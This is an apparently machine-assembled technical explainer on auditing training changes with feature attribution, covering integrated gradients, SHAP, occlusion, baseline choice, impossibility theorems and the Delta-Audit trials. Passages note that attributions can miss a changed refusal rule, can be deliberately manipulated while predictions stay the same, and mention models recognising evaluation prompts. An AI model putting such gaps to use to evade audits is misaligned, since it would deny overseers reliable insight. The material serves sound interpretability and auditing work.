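# Can feature attribution reliably audit what a training intervention changed?

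## What it means to audit a training change with feature attribution

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. In a language model, the parts are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a number such as the probability of the next token. Most work uses these methods to explain one prediction by one model. An auditor can also use them to compare a model before and after a training change, by scoring the same input in both versions and subtracting one set of scores from the other.

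*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small audit of this kind on a language model and a copy fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. The researchers gave both versions the same prompt about a headache and scored each of its words in each version. "Headache" had the highest score in the fine-tuned copy, but subtracting the original model's scores from the copy's showed that the score for "mild" had risen the most. This increase may mean that the training made the model give more weight to words that play a symptom down, but it could also come from the attribution method, its settings, or chance variation between training runs.

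A training intervention is any training step that turns one version of a model into another. For alignment training the two versions are the base model and the aligned model; for other training, "earlier" and "later" will do. The number that the scores explain is the target output. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, call the difference itself the delta attribution and write it as

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \phi_B(x) - \phi_A(x),$$

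where $\phi_A(x)$ and $\phi_B(x)$ are the lists of scores that the earlier model A and the later model B give to the parts of the same input $x$, for the same target output.

### What the stages of training change

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the goal as minimizing cross-entropy loss on a large corpus, which means raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A model at this stage continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, until it reliably answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to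 write responses that the second model rates highly. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) uses the term "alignment tuning" for training toward human values or preferences.

In all of these objectives, the loss or reward depends on the model's outputs and has no term for input features. Any change in which prompt words matter is therefore a by-product of training, and an auditor has to measure it.

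The by-product may also appear somewhere unexpected. Lin and colleagues (2024), as summarized in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), compared next-token probabilities before and after instruction tuning. Most of the shifts fell on stylistic tokens such as discourse markers and transitional words, while the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model. The choice of target output therefore matters, because an auditor who explains the probability of a factual word may see almost no change in a model whose manner of answering has changed completely. Fine-tuning can also have side effects outside its stated objective, which are the subject of *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). Where they occur, an auditor cannot learn what to look for by reading the training objective.

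Giving a base model and an instruction-tuned model the same prompt requires deciding how to format it. Instruction-tuned models are trained with formatting tokens that separate the request from the response, and those tokens may never have appeared in the base model's training data.

### How the methods assign scores

Feature attribution explains a single output by assigning a score to each of the input's $d$ features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one output. Each attribution method narrows them down with its own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the main methods into one notation, where $f(x)$ is the target output for the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and $\phi_i$ is the score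 of feature $i$.

The cheapest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for all features, but they describe the network's behaviour only near the given input. Where the output has levelled off, a feature's gradient is close to zero even if the output depends heavily on that feature.

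Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying a feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature gives a straight-line estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature went to zero. In a language model, each token enters as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of these products over the vector.

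Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with the levelling-off by looking at more than one point. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as a vector of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

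In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Occlusion removes a feature and measures what happens. If $x_{-i}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to its baseline value, then

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}).$$

It needs no gradients, so it also works for an auditor who can only query the model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all features. The score is

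$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. Calculating it exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 features. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, includes estimators that sample sets of features instead.

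LIME fits a simple substitute, or surrogate, to the model around one input. It makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, runs the model on all of them, and looks for an interpretable function $g$, usually linear, that reproduces the results:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ records which parts remain, $x_z$ is the resulting input, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated surrogates. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the scores. With a particular set of weights and no penalty, the same regression returns Shapley values.

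A function of two features is enough to make the methods disagree. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 - x_1^2 + x_1x_2$$

at the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is 6, with the baseline $(0, 0)$, where it is 0. The gradient for the first feature is $4 - 2x_1 + x_2 = 1$, and for the second it is $x_1 = 2$. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $1 \times 2 = 2$, a tie. For occlusion, setting $x_1$ to zero drops the output from 6 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero drops it from 6 to 4. The scores are 6 and 2, so the first feature now looks three times as important as the second.

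Both calculations are correct. The effect of $x_1$ flattens out as it grows, so the slope at $x_1 = 2$ understates what the feature contributed on the way to that value. Occlusion counts the joint term $x_1x_2$ in full for both features, so its scores add up to 8 when the output is only 6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the joint term equally, and both give scores of 5 and 1.

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. An auditor who compares two model versions therefore has to keep the method and all its settings fixed, or part of the difference in attributions will come from changes in the method or settings.

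For text generation there is one more step, because a response contains many outputs. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, treat a response as a series of next-token predictions. The importance of prompt token $n$ for response token $m$ is the drop in probability when the prompt token disappears:

$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_{m,/n})$$

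$Z_m$ is the prompt together with the response so far, and $Z_{m,/n}$ is the same text without token $n$. Rerunning the model without each token in turn is slow, so Wu and colleagues approximate the drop with gradient times input. The two-feature function gives some idea of how inaccurate such an approximation can be.

### Why an auditor needs both versions

Suppose an occlusion audit of the later model gives two features the scores 6 and 2. If the earlier model also gave them 6 and 2, the training changed nothing that this audit can detect. If the earlier scores were 1 and 2, the model has come to depend more on the first feature. If they were 9 and 2, it depends less on the first feature, even though that feature still has the highest score. The later model's scores are the same in all three cases, so computing them more carefully would not show which change occurred. Ciaperoni and colleagues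 call this problem explanatory underdetermination. It is worst for features that training suppressed, because their scores in the later model are low and easy to overlook.

Hemmat and Fatemi call the remedy an update audit. They compute both sets of scores with the same baseline and for the same class, the one the later model predicts. Their trials covered 45 pairs of small classical models, such as random forests and support vector machines, where fixing the target output is easy.

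Such an audit is harder with generated text, as a study by Wu and colleagues illustrates. They compared LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it, and measured how strongly and persistently the instruction words in a prompt influenced the response. On prompts from the Self-Instruct dataset, the average score was 1.13 for Vicuna and 0.94 for LLaMA, and Vicuna also scored higher on two other datasets. They concluded that instruction tuning leads a model to keep conditioning its response on the instruction.

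But they scored each model on its own response, so the target outputs differed along with the weights. Within Vicuna alone, the average was 1.23 for responses that followed the instruction and 0.89 for those that did not. That gap is wider than the one between the two models, even though the weights were the same. Some of the difference between LLaMA and Vicuna may therefore reflect the text they wrote more than how they used the prompt. Scoring one fixed response in both models removes this problem, but the base model might hardly ever produce that response.

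Regulation is another reason to compare versions. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a high-risk system that has already gone through a conformity assessment to undergo a new one after a substantial modification. However, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), compliance with the high-risk rules is not required until late 2027 or 2028.

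### Three claims that need different evidence

An auditor may want to claim only that something changed. A summary over many inputs, such as the average size of the delta attribution, can support this claim if it exceeds the noise floor, which is the size of difference that appears when nothing relevant has changed. Ordinary behavioural tests can often show this more easily. Ciaperoni and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a medical assistant that recommends urgent care in 90% of urgent cases before a change and 20% after it, a shift that is visible without attribution scores. Attribution is more useful for detecting a change when two versions give the same answers but may be using different parts of the input to reach them.

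A claim about which inputs the change affects requires an input-by-input comparison. Sorting inputs by the size of their delta attribution can show where behaviour changed in one model but mislead an auditor of another. Hemmat and Fatemi tested a similar method by correlating, across inputs, the total change in attribution with the change in output. For a random forest on images of handwritten digits, whose trees they had made shallower, the correlation was 0.94. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same images, which they had switched from 5 neighbours to 10, it was only 0.28, even though the average change in attribution was slightly larger than for the forest (65.8 against 60.2).

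Auditors usually care most about the claim that the later model now relies on a particular feature. For this to be true, the later model must depend on the feature more than the earlier one did. Averages over all features can't establish this. Two versions can share the same ten highest-ranked features while every score doubles, perhaps only because the later model is more confident, so Hemmat and Fatemi report the overlap of the top ten separately from the size of the change. The auditor needs the difference for the feature in question, and that difference should persist under a reasonable change of method or baseline. Even then, it may not be causal. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that people rarely state. If the feature is a word in the prompt, a direct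 test is to edit the word and see whether the later model's output changes more than the earlier model's.

To show that a particular set of training data caused a change, an audit also needs a control, such as a placebo fine-tune, in which a model is trained the same way on data without the suspect property. In the headache audit, the rise of "mild" held up across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, so it is less likely to be a fluke of one run. Ciaperoni and colleagues still describe such score differences as "primarily correlational".

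## What the difference between two attributions measures

The score for "mild" rose in the headache audit, but integrated gradients and Shapley values compute scores by comparing the model's output on the input with its output on a baseline, and training can change both outputs.

### How the differences add up

Both methods are complete. For integrated gradients this follows from the chain rule. The gradient along the line from $x'$ to $x$, multiplied by the direction of travel, is the rate at which the output changes, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the proof in this form:

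$$\sum_i \phi_i(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\cdot(x - x')\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(x')$$

Writing this once for the later model B and once for the earlier model A, with the same target output and baseline, and subtracting gives

$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i(x) = \big[f_B(x) - f_A(x)\big] - \big[f_B(x') - f_A(x')\big].$$

The delta attributions add up to the change in output at the input minus the change in output at the baseline, and the second term is easy to forget.

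Suppose the target output is the log-probability of a fixed response that recommends seeing a doctor. Training raises it from −10 to −8 on a patient's prompt, and from −14 to −9 on the baseline, where zero vectors replace the prompt. The attributions to the prompt's words add up to 4 in the earlier model and 1 in the later model, so the delta attributions add up to −3. The scores fell even though the response became more likely, because training made the model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor whatever the prompt contained. An auditor who saw only the scores might report that the model had stopped using the patient's symptoms.

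*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. The paper's models produced outputs between 0 and 1. In an audit, the output would have to be near zero at the baseline in both versions of the model, but the log-probability of an unlikely response is a large negative number. It is safer to report the change in output at the baseline separately from the scores.

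The baseline must also represent the same input for both models. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions about handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave different attributions for the two networks, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the baseline was a black image for both, the attributions matched.

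Integrated gradients has a second useful property, linearity in the model. The attribution of a weighted sum of two functions is the weighted sum of their attributions, so

$$\phi(f_B) - \phi(f_A) = \phi(f_B - f_A).$$

The delta attribution is the ordinary attribution of a single function, $D(x) = f_B(x) - f_A(x)$, which gives the change in output for every input. The same is true of gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline. These methods can therefore fail on $D$ in any of the ways they can fail on a single model's function.

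This second result requires both models to receive the same vectors. If fine-tuning updated the embedding table, "mild" enters the two models as different vectors, and there is no longer a single function of a common input to explain. The sum identity still holds, because it requires only that each model's own scores satisfy completeness.

Some attribution methods can score two networks differently even when their outputs agree on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the output backward through the network using special rules. With such a method, a delta attribution may reflect a change in the weights that had no effect on behaviour.

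### A changed rule with no difference in scores

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether a prompt contains each of two phrases, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the output be how strongly a model tends to refuse. The earlier model averages the two inputs, $f_A = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. The later model multiplies them, $f_B = x_1x_2$, so it refuses only when both phrases are present.

At the input $(1, 1)$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$, the gradient of $f_A$ is one half for each feature everywhere on the path. The gradient of $f_B$ for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so it averages one half. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both models, and both delta attributions are zero. But on a prompt with only the first phrase, the refusal output falls from 0.5 in the earlier model to 0 in the later one, a change that the attributions at $(1, 1)$ don't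 show.

Shapley values also miss the change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide products differently. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients splits $x_1^{100}x_2$ between the features in the ratio 100 to 1, following the exponents, while Shapley values split it evenly. For $x_1x_2$, the exponents are equal, so both methods split the product evenly.

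A third rule, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, produces a full refusal when either phrase is present. It gets the same scores again:

| Rule | Output at (1, 0) | Integrated gradients and Shapley values at (1, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1) | Occlusion at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both phrases needed | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either phrase enough | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

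The gradient and occlusion distinguish the three rules, but they can miss other differences. When either phrase is enough to trigger a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so occlusion scores both zero. It would also score both zero for a model that refused every prompt. If training turned the first model into the second, occlusion would show no difference, while the integrated-gradients scores would fall from 0.5 to 0.

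An auditor can guard against this by using two methods that fail in different cases, or by explaining more inputs. At $(1, 0)$, for example, integrated gradients gives the first phrase 0.5 under the averaging rule and 0 under the rule that requires both phrases.

### Unchanged behaviour with a large difference in scores

The opposite error is also possible, and in language models it depends on which number the auditor explains. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it might write next. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

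$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose training adds $5x_1$ to every logit. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^{5x_1}$. The factors cancel, so the probabilities don't change and the model writes the same text as before. But with a zero baseline and $x_1 = 1$, the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ for any single logit rises by 5.

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily while leaving the loss and its gradients with respect to the input unchanged. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". The usual training loss does not constrain such a shared shift because it depends only on the probabilities.

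Subtracting one logit from another removes the shift, since $(z_1 + g) - (z_2 + g) = z_1 - z_2$. Attributing the difference also helps explain why the model preferred one token to another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) has the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Explaining "barking" alone with gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction. Explaining why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" gives a more specific answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to large language models' mistakes by explaining the wrong token's logit minus that of a plausible alternative.

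An audit has to use the same pair of tokens in both versions. Even then, the difference can rise because the first token gained or because the second lost, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

The shared shift doesn't affect probabilities or log-probabilities either, but probabilities introduce a different problem because they level off near 0 and 1. Suppose that removing a word lowers the log-odds of a response, $\log(p/(1-p))$, by 2 in both models, and that the log-odds start at 2 in the earlier model and 6 in the later one. The probability then falls from 0.88 to 0.50 in the earlier model and from 0.998 to 0.982 in the later one. On the probability scale, the word's occlusion score would be 0.38 in the earlier model and 0.016 in the later one, more than 95% lower, although its effect on the log-odds is the same. Wu and colleagues measured importance as a drop in probability,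 so differences in confidence could also affect their comparison of LLaMA and Vicuna.

Probabilities may be the better scale for someone concerned with how often users will see a response, while log-odds or logit differences are better for asking whether the model's dependence on a word has changed.

Large differences in attribution can also come from how models treat inputs that never occur. SHAP fills in missing features with values from other examples, so its scores depend on the model's outputs for these artificial mixtures. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that a linear model and a tree-based model can make identical predictions on held-out data and still get different SHAP values. The linear model's score for feature $j$ is its weight times the feature's distance from its average, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the other features are, while the tree's score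 can depend on them. An auditor who saw only the scores might infer a change in behaviour that no test case would show. Sarpong and Commey note that people can also deliberately alter a model's attributions while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

### The impossibility theorems

The examples so far use functions chosen to make the methods fail. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that failures of this kind exist around every input, for every method that is complete and "linear". In their sense, a method is "linear" if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. This is different from linearity in the model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and "linear".

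Their question is how a model's output responds when feature $j$ moves a little, within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. Someone has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

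$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin, fair or biased, already achieves equality.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously within a range around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside that range, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

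With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose $x = 1$ and $x' = 0$, and two models both have $f(1) = 3$, but one rises between 0.9 and 1.1 while the other falls. Outside that range, both can be shaped so that $f(0) = 3$, which makes both attributions 0, or so that $f(0) = -2$, which makes both 5. The slope near the input doesn't constrain the attribution, because the output at the baseline can still vary. The second bracket of the sum identity reflects the same dependence on the baseline output.

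A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. People do draw such conclusions. In a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

In an audit, the earlier model and its attribution are fixed. Under the same assumptions, for any combination of local behaviour and delta attribution for feature $j$, there is a later model that has both. The delta can therefore be zero even when the output's response to the feature has completely reversed, or large when nothing has changed locally.

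Bilodeau and colleagues also showed that attribution can often fail outside the worst case their theorem concerns. This matters for comparing two real models, because training doesn't pick the worst case on purpose. For simple functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, they proved that a complete and linear method gets the direction of the effect at $x = 1$ wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

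They also ran experiments with ordinary neural networks, ten for each of eight datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved features up and down by 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also arises in practice. They don't give an error rate for delta attributions in language models, because the networks were small and the experiments compared attributions with each network's local behaviour.

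A better reply, for text, is that auditors often want to know what happens when a word disappears, which is a jump to the baseline rather than a small movement. Occlusion measures that jump by definition, and since it isn't complete, the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also applies only to continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. That restriction offers users of integrated gradients limited reassurance, because the refusal example above involved only presence and absence.

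The remaining way out is to assume that the function is simple. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete, are linear in the model, and give zero to features with no effect. For smooth functions, all such methods amount to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder:

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

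Here $x_0$ is any reference point, $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and $R$ is the remainder that a linear approximation of $f$ around $x_0$ leaves out. When the features lie between 0 and 1 and small changes in the model cause only small changes in its attribution, the size of the remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}LdM$, where $L$ measures how strongly the attribution changes with the model, $d$ is the number of features, and $M$ is the greatest curvature of $f$. If $f$ has no curvature, the gradient and the attribution agree.

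Because these methods are linear in the model, the bound also applies to the difference function $D$. Both models may be highly curved, but if training changed the output by nearly the same amount everywhere, or in proportion to the features, $D$ is nearly linear and the delta attribution is more trustworthy than either model's own attribution. Light fine-tuning might produce such a $D$. An auditor would have to check this, which is hard in a large network because the bound depends on the curvature of $D$ everywhere between the extremes of the input space.

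Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. Gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, but they become informative when slopes and curvature are known to be low. SHAP isn't informative about decision trees in general, but it becomes informative when the trees are shallow. Another remedy is to establish that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood and not just at one point. Günther and colleagues, who work with tabular data, conclude that a developer would have to vouch for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability before an auditor could learn much from the explanation.

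*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a separate result despite its name, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. This matters to auditors mainly because retraining alone can reorder features that carry the same information.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model. In one of their examples, the task is to detect whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, in models whose slope is at most 1. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. An auditor comparing two models can run both on the same edited inputs and subtract the outputs, which measures $D$ directly.

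### Choosing what to explain

The sum identity requires the same target output for both models, but the two models may generate different text. If each model is scored on its own response, the first bracket subtracts the log-probability of one response from that of another. A longer response usually has a lower log-probability because it has more tokens, so part of the result would reflect the difference in length.

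In their hypothetical medical case, Ciaperoni and colleagues explain the same response, a recommendation to seek immediate help, in both versions of the model, even though the later version seldom gives it. This choice is sensible for auditing a behaviour that training may have weakened. For a new behaviour, the later model's response is the natural target. Running the audit once with each response takes little extra work, and the log-probability of one response minus that of the other is a contrastive target that covers both.

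Lin and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens, so these tokens can dominate the change in a long response's total log-probability. An auditor who wants to know whether a factual answer now depends on different input words should compute attributions separately for the tokens that state the fact.

The format of the prompt raises a similar difficulty. The base model may never have encountered the chat template, the formatting tokens used with the aligned model. Giving both models the template therefore gives the base model unfamiliar input. Plain text is unfamiliar to the aligned model, and using it for both may hide the change. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their internal activations were similar at corresponding depths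 on ordinary web text, but the later layers differed on instruction prompts. If each model gets its usual format, the inputs differ, and the delta attribution mixes the effect of training with that of the template.

No format avoids all of these problems, but an auditor can limit them by running the comparison in both shared formats and keeping only the findings that appear in both. When the input includes the template, the auditor can also include it in the baseline. Integrated gradients then gives the template tokens zero attribution, because they are the same in the input and the baseline, and any change in how the model responds to the template alone becomes part of the baseline term.

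The difference between two attributions also depends on whether the scores are raw or normalized. Raw scores can all double just because the later model is more confident. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values turns them into shares and removes this effect. But a feature's share also depends on the other features' scores. If two features score 4 and 1 before training and 4 and 4 after it, the first feature's share falls from 80% to 50% even though its contribution is unchanged. Shares also no longer satisfy the sum identity. Raw scores are better evidence for a claim about one feature, while shares help show whether an apparent change is only a change of scale.

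### Delta-Audit's 45 comparisons

Hemmat and Fatemi tested delta attribution on five families of classical models: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours. For each family, they made three pairs of models that differed in one or a few settings, and trained every pair on three standard datasets: Breast Cancer (tumour measurements), Wine (chemical analyses) and Digits (handwritten digits). They computed the attributions by occlusion, with typical training values as the baseline.

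They used two measures to connect the attributions with behaviour. The conservation error is the average gap between the summed delta attributions and the change in output:

$$\text{DCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big|\sum_j \Delta\phi_j(x) - \Delta f(x)\Big|$$

where $\Delta f(x) = f_B(x) - f_A(x)$. The behaviour-attribution coupling (BAC) is the correlation that separated the forest from the nearest-neighbour classifier on the digit images. It relates $\sum_j|\Delta\phi_j(x)|$, the total size of the delta attribution, to $|\Delta f(x)|$ across inputs.

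Changes to a model's basic structure often gave a coupling close to 1. Gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small trees that correct each other's errors, gave the weakest results:

| Change | Dataset | Coupling | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, polynomial to radial kernel | Breast Cancer | 0.998 | 6.6 |
| Random forest, different rule for choosing features | Digits | 0.997 | 7.5 |
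| Random forest, unlimited depth to 5 levels | Wine | 0.98 | 8.0 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 3 to 5 | Wine | 0.04 | 6.5 |
| Gradient boosting, learning rate halved | Wine | −0.04 | 3.5 |

Averaged over its nine comparisons, the coupling was 0.81 for random forests and 0.17 for gradient boosting.

Hemmat and Fatemi contrast these structural changes with cosmetic ones, where the ten highest-ranked features stayed the same and the conservation error was zero. Five comparisons had exactly zero error, and all five seem to compare two copies of the same model. Three changed only the algorithm that searches for nearest neighbours, which affects speed but not the result. One changed the number of features a forest considers at each split from the square root of the total to its base-2 logarithm, but for Wine's 13 features both round down to 3. The last changed a kernel setting whose two options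 are equivalent on standardized data. These comparisons are good checks that the code works, but they don't test whether the method measures a small change as small.

The same kernel setting produced a coupling of 0.956 on Wine, which Hemmat and Fatemi list among their strongest results as a large structural change. The data were standardized there too, so the two models should be practically identical, and the correlation presumably comes from rounding errors. Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high even when the values being correlated are tiny.

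A more serious limitation is that the coupling uses only the total size of the delta attribution. If someone shuffled the scores among the features of every input, so that each change appeared beside the wrong feature, the coupling of 0.998 would stay exactly the same. Part of it is also built in. For occlusion,

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \Delta f(x) - \Delta f(x_{-j}),$$

so every delta attribution contains the change in output that the measure then correlates it with. A high coupling shows that attributions moved most where outputs moved most. It is no evidence that the model now relies on the features with the largest differences.

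The conservation error has a different flaw, because it leaves out the change in output at the baseline. By the sum identity, a complete method such as integrated gradients would have an error equal to the average of $|f_B(x') - f_A(x')|$, which is zero only if training left the baseline output unchanged. For example, the decision score in logistic regression is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Occlusion is complete for such a sum, so the average error of 0.53 that Hemmat and Fatemi report for this family consists entirely of change at the baseline. Switching to integrated gradients when the error is high, as they advise, would not bring it to zero, but subtracting $\Delta f(x')$ from $\Delta f(x)$ in the formula would.

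With that correction, a large error under occlusion would help identify features that act jointly. When the refusal model changes from averaging two phrases to requiring both, the occlusion scores at $(1, 1)$ rise from 0.5 to 1 for each phrase while the output stays at 1. The resulting error of 1 reveals a change that integrated gradients does not detect.

Hemmat and Fatemi also chose to explain the later model's predicted class. Using the earlier model's class instead raised the conservation error and lowered the coupling, which they took as support for their choice. This is weak support, given what the two measures leave out, and an auditor looking for a lost behaviour would still want to use the earlier model's class. The trials also had no independent evidence of which features each later model had come to rely on. Hemmat and Fatemi knew which settings they had changed, but knowing that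 a model has a new kernel or a shallower forest doesn't establish which features the change affected.

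## How the baseline input changes the result

A delta attribution can depend on the baseline even when both models are simple enough to write on one line. Take $f_A = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_B = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, so that training raised the first weight from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2. For linear models, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all agree: a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. The delta attribution is therefore

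$$\Delta\phi_i = (w^B_i - w^A_i)(x_i - x'_i).$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, three baselines give three different results:

| Baseline | Earlier model's scores | Later model's scores | Delta attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.2, 1 | 0.6, 2 | 0.4, 1 |
| (2, 0) | −1, 1 | −3, 2 | −2, 1 |

Feature 1 shows the larger change with the first baseline, and feature 2 does with the second. With the third, the change in feature 1 becomes negative. All three results are correct for their baselines. The third baseline, $(2, 0)$, contains more of feature 1 than the input does, so the score measures the effect of having less of it, and that effect became more negative as the weight grew. An auditor could take −2 to mean that the later model relies less on feature 1, when it actually relies on it more.

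A baseline of $(1, 0)$ would hide the change in feature 1 altogether, because the input and the baseline would have the same value for that feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts health risks partly from blood sugar. With a baseline of zeros, a blood sugar level of zero gets an attribution score of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

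### What it means for a word to be absent

Blood sugar at least has a typical value. Words don't, and researchers have several ways of representing a missing one.

A common baseline is the zero embedding, which replaces a word's vector with zeros. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses it to find which words lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to label a prompt as a test or as real use. The zeros are meant to carry no information, but ordinary tokens have nonzero vectors, and an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, isn't trained to treat zeros as missing input.

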